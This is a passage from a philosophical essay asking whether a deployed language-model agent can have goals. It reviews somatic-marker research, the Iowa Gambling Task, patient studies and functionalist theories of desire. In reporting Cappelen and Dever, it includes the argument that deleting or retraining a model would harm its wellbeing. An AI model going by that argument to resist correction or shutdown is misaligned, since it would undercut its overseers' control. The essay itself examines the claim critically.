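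The neuroscientist Anil Seth gives a related account in *Being You* (2021). He thinks that the brain constantly predicts its incoming signals and uses the errors to improve its predictions. For signals from inside the body, control matters more than accuracy. If the brain predicts a temperature of 37 degrees and the signals indicate 36, it could revise the prediction, but the person will live longer if it makes her shiver until the prediction comes true. Seth thinks emotions and moods are how such predictions feel from the inside. In his view, the deepest layer of the self is the experience of being a living body under regulation, which comes before any name or memory. He is mainly trying to explain consciousness, but his account implies that the predictions a body has to make true work like goals that no designer supplied.

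A thermostat also works to make its set temperature come true. Damasio and Seth can answer, much as Jonas did about the torpedo, that a thermostat loses nothing by failing, whereas a brain regulates the body that keeps it alive. This view is very close to enactivism, and some researchers combine the two. *Embodied cognition and circular causality* (Vernon, Lowe and colleagues, 2015), for example, treats the regulation of internal states as part of the self-maintenance that enactivists describe. But enactivists attribute norms to a bacterium whether or not it feels anything, while the affective view explains motivation by feelings. Damasio also proposed a particular route by which signals from the body reach the brain and influence decisions. Experiments can count against that proposal, but not against the enactivist claim that precariousness creates norms. Damasio does not think that only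 animals could have feelings, and he and Kingson Man have proposed building machines that have something like them.

### Elliot's decisions

Damasio's theory grew out of his work with patients at the University of Iowa. One of them, whom he called Elliot, had damage from a tumour to his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area above the eye sockets. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) reports that Elliot did as well as other people, or better, on tests of memory, attention and reasoning, and that he knew how people ought to behave. But he could not plan ahead, was very bad at making personal decisions, and kept choosing the wrong friends and business partners. He and similar patients also reacted weakly to emotional material, and Damasio suspected that this caused their bad decisions.

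Damasio called his explanation the somatic marker hypothesis. Suppose a woman is wondering whether to lend money to a cousin who has let her down before. As she pictures handing it over, her stomach tightens, because her brain has linked this kind of situation with how she felt last time. The tightening is a somatic marker, a bodily signal of how good or bad an option is likely to be. It may lead her to drop the idea before she has calculated anything, which leaves her fewer options to think through. Someone without such signals would have to reason about every option at length, and would either dither or choose badly. Somatic markers are also a possible answer to Dreyfus's question about how people find what is relevant without searching through everything they know.

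Damasio thought markers could work in two ways. In the "body loop", the stomach tightens and the brain registers it. In the "as-if loop", the brain produces the activity that a tight stomach would cause, without the stomach tightening. He also thought markers could influence people who were unaware of them.

### Four decks of cards

Damasio's colleague Antoine Bechara and others designed the Iowa Gambling Task to test these ideas. A player gets $2,000 in play money and turns over a hundred cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. The player wins money on every card but also loses money on some. Nobody tells the player how the decks differ or when the game will end.

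| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in ten cards | Result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, totalling $1,250 | –$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | –$250 |
| C | $50 | five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

If $w$ is the win on each card, $n$ the number of losses in ten cards and $\ell$ the average loss, then a card is worth on average

$$w - \frac{n}{10}\,\ell$$

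which comes to –$25 for A and B and +$25 for C and D. The experimenters assumed that players could not work this out during the game and would have to go by feel.

In the original 1994 study, 44 healthy people gradually moved to decks C and D, while six patients with ventromedial damage kept preferring A and B. Two years later, the Iowa group measured how well the players' skin conducted electricity, which increases with slight sweating. Seven patients and twelve healthy players all reacted to wins and losses. After a while the healthy players, but not the patients, also began to sweat before they took a card, and more so before a card from a bad deck.

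A third experiment, published in 1997, attracted the most attention. The researchers kept interrupting ten healthy players and six patients to ask what they thought was going on. They reported that healthy players began sweating before risky choices, and avoiding them, while they still couldn't say which decks were bad. Some never could explain the game but still played well. Half of the patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them. The body seemed to have been guiding the healthy players, and knowledge seemed useless without that guidance.

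### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the healthy players had known more than they said. The Iowa researchers had asked them to tell all they knew and felt about the game, and people often leave things out when answering such open questions. Maia and McClelland had twenty students answer those questions during the game and another twenty answer more precise ones. Students in the second group rated each deck, estimated its wins and losses, and said which deck they would choose if they had to stick to one. The two groups played about equally well, so the more precise questions had probably not helped students learn the game.

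From the first set of questions, asked after twenty cards, most students in the second group could identify a deck that had been among the best in their own experience. They identified good decks more reliably than they chose them. When they did choose well, their estimates nearly always justified the choice, and one apparent exception was a student who seemed to be choosing at random. Maia and McClelland also point out that the 1997 evidence that people chose well before they had any knowledge of the decks was not statistically significant.

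In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) reply that the hypothesis was always mainly a claim that emotional signals, conscious or not, help people act on what they know, rather than a claim about unconscious knowledge. Damasio's 1994 statement that markers could be conscious supports this. They add that the healthy students did not always act on what they knew, which in their view leaves a role for emotion. Maia and McClelland (2005) have a simpler explanation, that a sensible player sometimes tries an inferior deck to learn more about it.

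Some patients knew which decks were bad and had been told to win money, but still lost. This is good evidence that knowing which option is better can fail to move someone to take it, and that motivation includes something these patients lacked. But it doesn't show that they lacked a signal from the body. The bad decks look excellent at first, because the $1,250 loss in deck B doesn't appear until around the ninth card. Players therefore have to give up a choice that has been paying well, and people with this kind of brain damage find that difficult in simpler tasks too. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards so that the bad decks had no early advantage, patients did about as well as healthy people. If the patients lacked the markers that good decisions require, they should have failed that version as well. Bechara and colleagues answer that dropping an old habit itself takes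 an emotional "stop" signal, which may be true but gives such signals a smaller role than the original theory did.

The sweating is ambiguous too. In one experiment that Dunn and colleagues review, researchers changed the game so that the good decks had the bigger wins and losses, and players sweated more before taking a good card. They may have been responding to how much was at stake. In another experiment, researchers divided 96 students into three groups by how well they played. Only the best third showed a stronger bodily reaction before bad choices, although the middle third had also learned to choose well.

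### The squirrel and the cat

Damasio's account also has a problem with the order of events. He wrote that a squirrel that saw a cat "was jolted by the body state, and ran". *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, objects that a body reacts this way only after the brain has evaluated what the animal sees. The squirrel's heart races at the cat and not at a passing leaf, so something in the squirrel had already classed the cat as bad. The racing heart might help to pass this evaluation on, but it cannot be its source. Maia and McClelland note that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex connects directly to the striatum, a part of the brain that helps to select actions, and that a detour through the body would be slower and noisier.

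Damasio has an answer, but it shifts his claim to the origin of evaluations. Cats are bad for squirrels because cats injure them, and the squirrels that stay alive are those whose brains have come to treat cats as bad. The body could then be the reason evaluations exist at all, even if it plays little part in any particular decision. Linquist and Bartol, in *Two Myths About Somatic Markers*, similarly separate the evidence that emotion matters in practical decisions from Damasio's account of the mechanism. Someone can accept that emotion matters and still doubt the mechanism, and this seems to be the best reading of the card experiments.

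### Choosing well without the body's signals

If decisions depend on continuing signals from the body, people who have lost many of those signals should decide badly. *Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage* (North and O'Carroll, 2001) reports a study in which people with complete tetraplegia from an injury at the base of the neck played the gambling task. Their spinal cords carry much less information to the brain from below the injury. These patients chose the same kinds of card as matched healthy players and won about as much money.

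However, a spinal injury leaves several routes from the body to the brain intact. The vagus nerve, which carries signals from the heart and gut, bypasses the spinal cord. Hormones travel in the blood, and the brain still receives signals from the face. North and O'Carroll suggest that these routes may be at least as influential as the spinal one. It is also unclear how much feeling is lost, since some studies have found weaker emotions after spinal injury and others have not.

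Pure autonomic failure is a better test. In this disease, which usually begins in middle age, people lose the nerves that control automatic responses such as sweating and changes in heart rate. Their hearts do not race at a threat, so the brain has no such change to register. Heims and colleagues (2004), in *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback*, found that patients with the disease were unimpaired on the gambling task and on tests of recognising facial expressions and understanding other people. They did worse only on a test of attributing emotions, which may depend more on having feelings oneself. According to Dunn and colleagues, the six patients played the gambling task better than the healthy comparison group. The sample is small, but that cannot explain away a difference opposite to the one predicted.

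The evidence in Damasio's favour is weaker. Twenty people with peripheral neuropathy, which reduces the signals that nerves send to the brain, did slightly worse than healthy players. When Dunn and colleagues wrote their review, the Iowa group had published this result only in conference abstracts.

Damasio can say that these patients use the as-if loop, having learned long ago what a racing heart is like. But brain scans of fifteen people with autonomic failure showed less grey matter in areas that represent the body's state, so that loop might be damaged too. Dunn and colleagues object that the theory is nearly impossible to disprove, because some route from the body is always intact and the as-if loop is always available. This is a fair criticism of the hypothesis about decisions. It also shows how much Damasio has already conceded, because if the as-if loop is enough, a person can decide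 well without any help from her body at the time.

### Wanting things while almost unable to move

Locked-in syndrome, usually caused by a stroke in the brainstem, typically leaves people unable to speak or to move much more than their eyes. If motivation depended on being able to act on the world with one's body, they should have very little.

Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, sent a questionnaire to 168 members of a French patients' association. Ninety-one replied, and 65 gave enough information to analyse. They rated their lives on a scale from –5, the worst period of their lives, to +5, the best period before their illness. Forty-seven counted as happy, with a median of +3, and eighteen as unhappy, with a median of –4. Those who had been locked in longer were more likely to be happy. People may adapt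 over the years, or unhappy patients may die sooner.

The patients' wishes are better evidence about goals than their happiness is. Unhappy patients tended to be dissatisfied with their recreation and with how they got around in the community, which suggests that they still wanted to go out and do things. Fifty-eight per cent of patients did not want doctors to revive them if their hearts stopped, and even among the happy patients, only half wanted to be revived. But only four of the 59 who answered the question about euthanasia wanted it. A patient who does not want to die now, but does not want to be revived later, is ranking possible futures for herself. On the definition used here, she is self-directed, even though someone else has to carry out almost everything she decides.

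Bruno and colleagues warn that people with the worst lives may not have replied to the survey, and that patients who needed a carer's help to answer may have wanted to please the carer. Seventy per cent of the 65 had also regained some movement in their limbs, so most were no longer completely paralysed. Still, these problems are more likely to have inflated the happiness scores than to have made patients report wishes they didn't have.

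The survey counts less against the affective view than against the view that wanting things requires an ability to move about and handle them. The stroke mainly cuts off the brain's commands to the muscles. Locked-in patients still get hungry, and many can feel touch and pain, so they keep most of what Damasio and Seth mean by a body. Damasio has suggested that these patients may be unusually calm, because the brain can no longer express emotions through the muscles and so gets less feedback from them. But the eighteen people who rated their lives as close to the worst they had ever known do not seem to have been calm.

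### A working body and nothing to do

Damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that includes the striatum, can cause the opposite problem, in which a person stops doing anything on her own initiative. Neurologists call this auto-activation deficit. The French neurologist Dominique Laplane, who described the condition in the 1980s, found that his patients could sit for hours doing nothing without being bored. Many said that their minds were empty. They were not paralysed, most were not depressed, and they could usually do a task well when someone asked them to. In one case, a man stood for 45 minutes with his hands on a lawnmower, unable to begin, until his son told him to move.

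Liane Schmidt and colleagues tested thirteen such patients in *Disconnecting Force from Money* (2008) and compared them with thirteen people with unmedicated Parkinson's disease. Both groups did equally well when told how hard to squeeze a handgrip. The experimenters then offered varying amounts of money for squeezing. The patients with Parkinson's disease squeezed harder for more money, but those with auto-activation deficit did not. Yet the two groups had similar skin responses to the money. As far as this measure can show, the larger sum still registered in the bodies of the patients with auto-activation deficit but no longer affected how hard they squeezed.

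This result is awkward for Damasio when combined with the one from the six people with autonomic failure. Those six chose well without the bodily reaction, and these thirteen had the reaction but did not act on it. He could reply that his theory gives the basal ganglia a role in representing and regulating the body, and that sweaty skin is a poor guide to what someone feels. Both replies are reasonable, but the most straightforward interpretation is that evaluating an outcome and acting to pursue it are separate processes, and that a healthy body does not guarantee the second.

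The gambling task would be a poor way to detect such a problem, because the experimenter presents the options and waits for a choice. Studies of apathy after brain injury partly support this. Njomboro, Deb and Humphreys (2012), in *Apathy symptoms modulate motivational decision making on the Iowa gambling task*, linked apathy to performance on the task, but *Distinct Neuropsychological Correlates of Cognitive, Behavioral, and Affective Apathy Sub-Domains* found that none of its three apathy scores predicted performance.

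The man with the lawnmower is a little like the website agent, which does nothing until an instruction or an alert arrives and then works through a long job competently. He has a living body with needs, so the lack of one cannot be what stops him from starting on his own. A timer that started the agent every two minutes would make it self-starting in the most superficial sense, but nobody would conclude that it had begun to care about the site. So a body may help to explain caring, but it does not seem to explain self-starting.

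### Everyone in these studies grew up in a body

The patients' histories limit what we can conclude from these cases. A woman whose autonomic nerves fail at fifty has already learned what fear, relief and embarrassment are like, and what money is good for. Most people in the locked-in survey had their strokes years earlier, but they too had once been able to walk. The patients' brains are also living organs that need oxygen and sugar and help regulate the rest of the body. These cases therefore make it doubtful that motivation needs constant signals from the body, but they cannot show that motivation could have arisen in something that never had a body.

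No human case is likely to show this. People born unable to feel pain come closest, and they certainly want things, but they still get hungry, cold and tired. A baby who felt nothing from her body would probably not survive without constant care, and if she seemed to want nothing, it would be hard to tell whether the missing feelings or some wider damage was the cause.

A defender of the affective view can therefore argue that states count as wanting because they grew out of the regulation of a body. The as-if loop makes this claim about origins harder to defend. When the loop guides a decision, the brain uses a stand-in for the body, which works because of its effects on attention and choice. An exact copy with a different origin would have the same effects. Damasio could reply that origin still matters, as it does for a banknote, since even a perfect forgery is worthless. But wanting could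 also depend only on what a state does, just as a key works if it fits the lock, regardless of who made it.

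## Functionalism: a goal is a state that does a certain job

Functionalists think that wanting depends only on what a state does. Desire is one of their easier cases, because most philosophers already explain it largely by its effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, the most widely held theory is that only a disposition to act is essential to desire. On this theory, Nora desires tea if she is disposed to get herself some. She may also look forward to it and keep thinking about it, but these are side effects. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes a theory of this kind, in which desire is whatever works with belief to produce action, with or without a particular feeling.

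The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated how the job of a goal differs from that of a belief. A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose both lists include butter, but the man has put margarine in his basket. The detective should correct his list, whereas the shopper should change what is in the basket. A belief is like the detective's list and a desire is like the shopper's. By this standard, the website agent has something like a desire, because it changes the site when it finds the checkout down, while a monitoring program would only update its record. Neither role requires a body, although the shopper needs one to change what is in his basket.

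### Three theories of what a desire does

*Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) starts from Robert Stalnaker's definition, which covers belief and desire together. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. Nora fills the kettle because she wants tea and believes the kettle works. If the kettle is broken, she fails to make tea but still wants it just as much. The website agent reverses the update, which would restore the site if the update caused the fault. By Stalnaker's definition, the agent therefore wants the site up, provided it has beliefs.

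Daniel Dennett started from prediction. We can predict what a system will do from its physics or from its design. We can also take what he called the intentional stance, which means working out what the system ought to believe and want, and then assuming that it will act sensibly. Suppose the logs make it 80% likely that the update broke the checkout and 20% likely that a full database did. A sensible agent picks the action $a$ with the highest expected value

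$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

where $s$ stands for a possible cause, $P(s)$ for its probability and $U(a,s)$ for how good the result would be. If a working site is worth 1 and a broken one 0, reversing the update is worth 0.8 and clearing the database 0.2, so we should expect the agent to reverse the update. If it only wanted the alerts to stop, muting them would be worth 1, and we should expect it to do that. Nobody can yet make such predictions by reading through billions of weights. For Dennett, reliable prediction of this kind is all it takes for the agent to have the desire. But the stance has to predict well, and "it wants to document the outage" might have been a better guide to the agent that kept filing incident reports.

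Timothy Schroeder defended a different theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). *Desire* (Schroeder 2006) lists three candidates for the essence of desire: it leads to action, it disposes us to pleasure, or it opens us to learning from rewards. Schroeder favours learning. On his theory, to desire something is to represent it as a reward, meaning that the representation helps produce the signal the system learns from. This signal is the $r$ in the temporal-difference formula that Dreyfus needed for his rabbit. Nora wants tea if her brain raises $r$ when it registers that she has tea, and so strengthens whatever she did to get it. In people, Schroeder identified the signal with the release of dopamine. He thought that desire normally leads to action and pleasure but does not consist in them.

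On Schroeder's theory, by contrast, the agent on duty does not want the website up, however hard it works, because its weights are fixed and it receives no reward. There was a reward in training, but usually a separate program checked the result and produced it. Only the model and that program together represented anything as a reward, unless the model judged its own attempts, as it does in some training methods. The agent could write in its notes that reversing updates tends to work, and act on this the next night. That is learning, but probably not the kind Schroeder had in mind, because no reward signal strengthens anything.

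It seems odd, though, that freezing the weights could remove a desire without changing any decision. A woman who could no longer learn from rewards but still ran into a burning house to fetch her son would surely want him out. Schroeder could doubt that such a woman is possible, because in people the dopamine system supports both learning and initiative, and damage to it tends to impair both. That may be true of people, but a deployed language model acts towards an end without learning from reward, so we can't tell from his evidence about brains which of the two matters for desire.

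### Thinking without any senses

Someone who thinks goals require a body can object that these theories assume a system with beliefs, and that a system without senses could not have beliefs. The philosopher David Chalmers disagrees. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), he defines a pure thinker as a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental imagery. He defines sensing broadly, to include any input from outside, any sensory experience, any picture-like representation and awareness of one's own body.

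The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described something close to a pure thinker. His "floating man" comes into existence fully formed in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, and Avicenna thought the man would still be sure that he exists. But the floating man has working senses that he isn't using. Chalmers prefers the example of an AI system with no inputs or outputs. It starts by judging that one plus one is two, and eventually proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

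We seem able to conceive, without contradiction, of a system that thinks but cannot sense. Chalmers holds that whatever we can conceive of in this way is possible unless something defeats the inference. Scientists might discover, for example, that thinking has a hidden essence that includes sensing. He therefore looks for theories that would defeat the inference. Some researchers tie concepts to the senses, and others tie thought to the environment, tools, the body or movement. Each theory has a strong version about all thinking and a weak version about some of it, and only a strong version would rule out pure thinkers. Chalmers thinks the evidence favours the weak versions. The concept of red may well depend on vision, but the concept of two does not seem to depend on any sense.

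He calls these arguments "far from conclusive". An enactivist will say that the hidden essence is the self-maintaining activity of living things, and that the solitary calculator seems conceivable only to people who have not thought about what thinking is. But she would still have to show that doing arithmetic requires being alive. There is evidence that the sensory and motor parts of the brain contribute to some human concepts, but it falls well short of showing this.

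Chalmers also concedes that a human with no senses from birth would very probably never learn to think, and that a pure thinker could not fully grasp what "red", "loud", "painful", "walking" or "dancing" means. It could understand space as a mathematical structure, but perhaps not as we experience it. It could suppose that something causes its thoughts, but it could not think about Barack Obama or water as we do, because nothing would connect it to them. Adding language removes some of these limits. A being that could also read and write could think about Obama by relying on other people's use of his name, as most of us do with Plato. The website agent is closer to this second being. By Chalmers's working definition it is not a pure thinker, because text counts as a sensory input. He does not claim that language models think.

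### From thinking to wanting

Chalmers's definition of thinking includes desiring, but he treats judging as the standard case, and his examples establish only judging. Motivation requires more than thought, since a being could judge that there are infinitely many primes without wanting to know whether there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two.

A pure thinker can't move anything, but it could act mentally. Imagine two such thinkers. In the first, theorems simply occur one after another. The second works on the problem about pairs of primes for a year, drops approaches that fail, and returns to the problem after every distraction. The two may think equally well, but only the second seems to want a proof. On Stalnaker's account it does want one, if choosing what to think about counts as acting. Unlike the first, it selects and continues its own thoughts, and this is a difference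 in function.

The limits Chalmers places on such a being's thought would also limit what it could want. It could want a proof, or an explanation of its own thoughts, but it could want a hot bath only in the way that someone blind from birth might want a red coat. It would lose nothing by failing to find the proof, so this example supports functionalism only for goals in the thin sense, which requires no stake in the outcome.

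### Vulcans and weather watchers

In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers imagines Vulcans, a more extreme version of the unemotional species in *Star Trek*. They are conscious, and they see and think, but they never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. He supposes they could still want to advance science or help the people around them. Chalmers uses them to ask whether such beings would have moral status, but they are also a good test of the affective view.

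If a Vulcan doctor gives up a holiday and works through the night to save a patient, changing the treatment when it fails, it would be strange to say that she does not want the patient to live. A follower of Damasio can object that Elliot made terrible decisions, but Elliot had lost part of a brain that had evolved to use feelings, whereas a Vulcan's brain would rank options some other way. Damasio's account of how humans come to want things may be right without applying to every possible creature. However, the Vulcan doctor is conscious, so her case does not show that an unconscious system could want anything.

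Many philosophers explain pleasure in terms of desire, which is another reason to doubt that pleasure is the basis of desire. The Brains Blog's *Pleasure and Desire* calls their view the dominant one. On this view, a pleasure is an experience that someone wants to have or to continue. If so, a creature has to be able to want things before it can feel pleasure, so pleasure can't explain how wanting is possible.

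Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994) describes "weather watchers", intelligent, sentient creatures that are rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They hope for sun or rain but have neither the capacity nor the disposition to behave in any way. If such creatures are possible, desire cannot be a disposition to act. Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018) works through a paper by Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, who defend the disposition theory, and remarks that they seem to have found this counterexample particularly bothersome.

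One could answer that a weather watcher would make it rain if it could, and so has a disposition to do so. Milligan objects in *Whimsical Desires* that if such broad conditions are allowed, everyone who wants anything automatically has a disposition to bring it about, which makes the theory uninformative. A better answer is that the watchers act mentally, as when one that hopes for rain keeps its attention on the dark cloud in the west. Strawson meant outward behaviour, so a theory that counts mental acts can accept his watchers. The locked-in patients are the closest real people to the watchers, but they could still answer a questionnaire.

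Strawson also concluded that wanting is tied to pleasure and displeasure. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees that the watchers refute the disposition theory but finds little argument for this tie. The Vulcans give a reason to doubt it. If the watchers and the Vulcans are both possible, desire requires neither feeling nor outward action.

| What desire requires | Website agent on duty | Vulcan | Weather watcher | Thermostat |
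|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition to act (Stalnaker) | yes, if it has beliefs | yes | only if mental acts count | only if it has beliefs |
| Success of the intentional stance (Dennett) | yes, as far as it predicts well | yes | no behaviour to predict | barely |
| Learning from reward (Schroeder) | no | if it learns this way | if it learns this way | no |
| Capacity for pleasure | unknown | no | yes | no |

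But a weather watcher could also be a Vulcan. It would expect rain and judge rain better than sun, but it would feel nothing about this, do nothing, and pay no extra attention to the clouds. Its state seems to be an opinion about rain rather than a desire for it. Perhaps a desire requires some feature such as feeling or action, but no particular one. Some philosophers hold a "holistic" theory of this kind, on which a desire is any state that has enough of the typical features of desire. Cappelen and Dever's list, taken from Schroeder, includes acting to get the thing, taking pleasure in it, believing that it is good, noticing reasons to have it, and having one's attention caught by information about it. The website agent acts, attends to the relevant alerts, and can state reasons for keeping the site up. We don't know whether it takes pleasure in anything. A holistic theory makes it a borderline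 case, which seems about right.

### From answering a question to having a desire

Cappelen and Dever start from the observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions such as "What is the capital of France?", and they think it is a mistake to start from a theory of desire. They argue that something that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and therefore has beliefs. Answering is also an action, actions require intentions, and anything with an intention has the goal of carrying it out. Since beliefs and desires together produce action, a system that acts on its beliefs presumably has desires too. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, which they call the Whole Hog Thesis.

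They say they are not functionalists, because they treat these links as evidence rather than as a definition. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we conclude that he is the murderer, even though he could be innocent. In the same way, they say, Searle's Chinese room shows at most that a system might answer questions without understanding them, not that ChatGPT is likely to be doing so.

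The argument depends heavily on the opening observation, because someone who doubts that ChatGPT has goals can equally doubt that it "answers" in the full sense. Cappelen and Dever reply that people can tell what has a mind with a success rate they would put at well over 99%. Even ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, fooled people only briefly. But people achieved that success rate in a world where almost everything that could hold a conversation was human. Their reliability may not carry over to language models, which learn from human writing and so should be expected to converse fluently whether or not they have minds.

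### Do the body and pleasure matter to this argument?

Cappelen and Dever discuss several versions of the objection that ChatGPT has no body. One is that it does not inhabit our world. They answer that it runs on physical machines and that there is only one world. Corporations also act in that world without having bodies. A more serious version, from the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, is that a system has beliefs about the world only if it can revise them in response to evidence. They reply that plenty of people are bad at this and still have beliefs, and that ChatGPT can do it. For example, a user draws a marble from a bag of 999 large red ones and a single small blue one. ChatGPT is 99.9% confident that the marble is red, but revises this when the user mentions that the marble is small.

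A critic may say that ChatGPT only received more text. Cappelen and Dever answer that being told something is a way of finding out about the world, and that our own contact with the world is indirect too, since it goes through our sense organs. They also think it doesn't matter that ChatGPT can't look into the bag, because someone who doubts one piece of testimony can ask for more. But if the speaker is lying, a second report from them is much weaker evidence than looking. Still, Cappelen and Dever are right that a system can have information about things it has never touched, and Chalmers's argument supports this.

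This defends beliefs, but most of the critics discussed so far were worried about stakes. Cappelen and Dever address stakes when they discuss wellbeing. They argue that ChatGPT wants to answer questions, and that deleting it or training it on falsehoods would thwart this want and so make its "life" go worse. They answer the objection that nothing changes for ChatGPT when it fails by arguing that a person's life can go worse after her death if her projects fail, although nothing else changes for her. They add that a model's wellbeing might be so slight that it would almost never outweigh even moderate harm to a human.

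Jonas argued that a torpedo has no purpose because it has nothing to lose, whereas Cappelen and Dever infer that ChatGPT has something to lose because it has goals. Their inference works only if goals in the thin sense are enough for wellbeing, which Jonas would deny. The example of the dead does not settle the question, because a novelist whose book fails after her death cared about it while she was alive.

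Cappelen and Dever give three replies to the claim that a system needs to be able to feel pleasure in order to have desires:

- Some desires have no pleasure attached. Dever wants to run yet another 50-kilometre race, but takes no pleasure in seeming to have done so.
- If desire does need pleasure, "pleasure" could mean a state that does the motivating, whatever it feels like, and a language model could have such a state.
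- If desire needs pleasure that one actually feels, then the evidence that language models have desires is also evidence that they feel pleasure.

The race shows that a particular desire can lack pleasure, but Dever can still enjoy other things, so the Vulcans, who enjoy nothing, are a better example. Defining pleasure as a motivating state restates the functionalist theory of desire, so it won't persuade anyone who rejects that theory. The inference from desire to felt pleasure is legitimate in form. If we are sure that Smith shot Jones, and only someone with a gun could have done so, we can infer that Smith had a gun. But this works only when the evidence that Smith shot Jones is stronger than the evidence that he had no gun. A language model would write much the same sentences about its enjoyment whether or not it felt any, because it learned from people who do feel it. So if desire requires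 felt pleasure, we should be less confident that language models have desires.

### Does a thermostat want the room to be warm?

A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heating on when its sensor reads 18. This would tend to bring the room to 20 degrees if the sensor is right, so on Stalnaker's definition the thermostat seems to want a warm room. The AI researcher John McCarthy said in 1979 that thermostats have simple beliefs, such as that the room is too cold. Most people think a definition on which a thermostat wants something must be too generous.

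Defenders of the disposition theory can point out that Stalnaker was defining desire for a "potentially rational agent", whose desires combine with many different beliefs to produce different actions. If the boiler breaks, the thermostat keeps calling for heat, whereas Nora would light a fire, put on a jumper or go next door. The website agent is more like Nora, because it tries another repair when one fails. This makes wanting a matter of degree, which Dennett accepted. He thought that if we kept adding sensors to a thermostat, and other ways to warm the house, there would be no moment at which it acquired real beliefs and desires. For an ordinary thermostat, the intentional stance adds nothing to what we know from the wiring, so there is very little point in attributing desires to it.

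Flexibility answers the thermostat case well, but it doesn't cover a case described by the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man is disposed to turn on every radio he sees that is off. He doesn't want to hear music or news, and he sees nothing good about the radios being on. Even if he resourcefully found batteries and repaired loose wires, it would be odd to say that he wants the radios on in the way Nora wants tea. Something similar could be true of the website agent. It can explain why a working checkout is good for the shop, but anyone who has read about shops could do the same. The explanation would support attributing a desire in Quinn's fuller sense to the agent only if it also affected what the agent does, for instance if the agent stopped restoring the site when it learned that the site was defrauding customers.

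Schroeder's theory excludes the thermostat more simply, because a thermostat does not learn from reward. But a reinforcement-learning program of a few dozen lines can learn to steer a dot through a maze, with the dot's arrival as its reward. If that is enough, the theory has the odd result that this program wants the dot to arrive, while the website agent, which can plan and explain a repair, wants nothing. Schroeder could require a richer representation of the reward, but then representation would explain part of what he meant learning to explain.

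### Playing a character who wants something

Unlike a thermostat, a language model can express a desire without having it, just as a novel can portray a jealous man without being jealous. Language models have learned from a vast number of stories, letters and complaints by people who wanted things, so they can easily write the part of an engineer who is desperate to get a website working again. In a 2023 paper, Shanahan and colleagues proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a character, which lets us describe the character's wishes without attributing them to the model.

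Cappelen and Dever answer that playing a role is a sophisticated mental act. An actor needs a plan to portray the character and beliefs about what the character would say. If Shanahan and colleagues deny that the model wants to answer a question, they would have to say that it wants to portray someone who wants to answer it. This is a good reply if "role-play" means what actors do, but it doesn't address a simpler version of the objection, that the model only computes what the character would say next, without acting or intending anything.

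Another possibility is that users are the ones pretending, as children at a tea party pretend that leaves are cups. Cappelen and Dever object that children can stop pretending, or decide that a leaf is now a plate, while nobody can decide that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" was really a question about films. This is a convincing argument that users sincerely take the model to have answered them, but they could still be wrong.

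A functionalist has a better reply in the case of the website, because the character there has real tools. Simulating a calculation produces a real answer, although simulating a storm produces no real rain. If wanting means selecting and adjusting actions until an end is reached, it is like calculation, and a system that simulates an engineer's wanting well enough and can change the site has the goal that the engineer would have. If wanting requires a feeling or a life at risk, it is more like the storm. The simulation objection therefore has force mainly for those who already think desire is more than a functional state.

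Functionalists must also explain whose goal this is. The same weights could play a saboteur if the operator changed the instruction. An actor who plays Macbeth does not want to be king of Scotland, and we can tell because his own wishes explain why he goes on stage and goes home afterwards. If a language model has goals that stay the same whichever character it plays, the engineer's goal may be only part of a performance. If it has no such goals, the engineer's dispositions are the only ones there, and they belong to the model, the software and the instruction together. We can find out by changing the character and seeing which goals, if any, the model keeps pursuing.

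## The middle view: an environment is needed, a physical body is not

Ma and Narayanan think that a system needs surroundings to have goals of its own, but that files and web pages will do. In their view, a system that only manipulates symbols has no basis for preferring one symbol to another. This position falls between two others. Functionalists see no reason why the pure thinker that Chalmers imagined, which has no surroundings, couldn't want a proof. Most of the functionalists' opponents say a system needs a living body or a world of human roles.

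### From symbols to better and worse

Ma and Narayanan are mainly arguing about intelligence. They attribute it to anything that has motivation, can predict, understands cause and effect, and learns from experience. In their view, only prediction is possible without grounding, and none of the four requires a body. Their argument about motivation goes like this:

1. To pursue a goal, a system has to know how things are and how they should be, and to rank what it perceives as better or worse for that goal.
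2. Symbols alone have no such ranking. To a system that only predicts text, "paid" and "declined" are just two words that tend to appear in different places.
3. So the ranking has to come from things outside the symbols, to which the symbols refer.
4. An environment can tie symbols to things if it follows consistent rules and responds to what the system does.
5. A digital environment can do this.
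6. So a system can have motivation without a physical body.

Steps 4 and 5 are plausible. "Declined" appears in the log when the website agent breaks the payment service and stops appearing when the agent repairs it. After enough repetitions, the word is tied to failed orders about as firmly for the agent as for the operator.

Step 3 is weaker, because it runs two jobs together. Let $g(x)$ be the thing that a symbol $x$ refers to, and let $v$ be a measure of how good that thing is. The system should prefer $x$ to $y$ when

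$$v(g(x)) > v(g(y))$$

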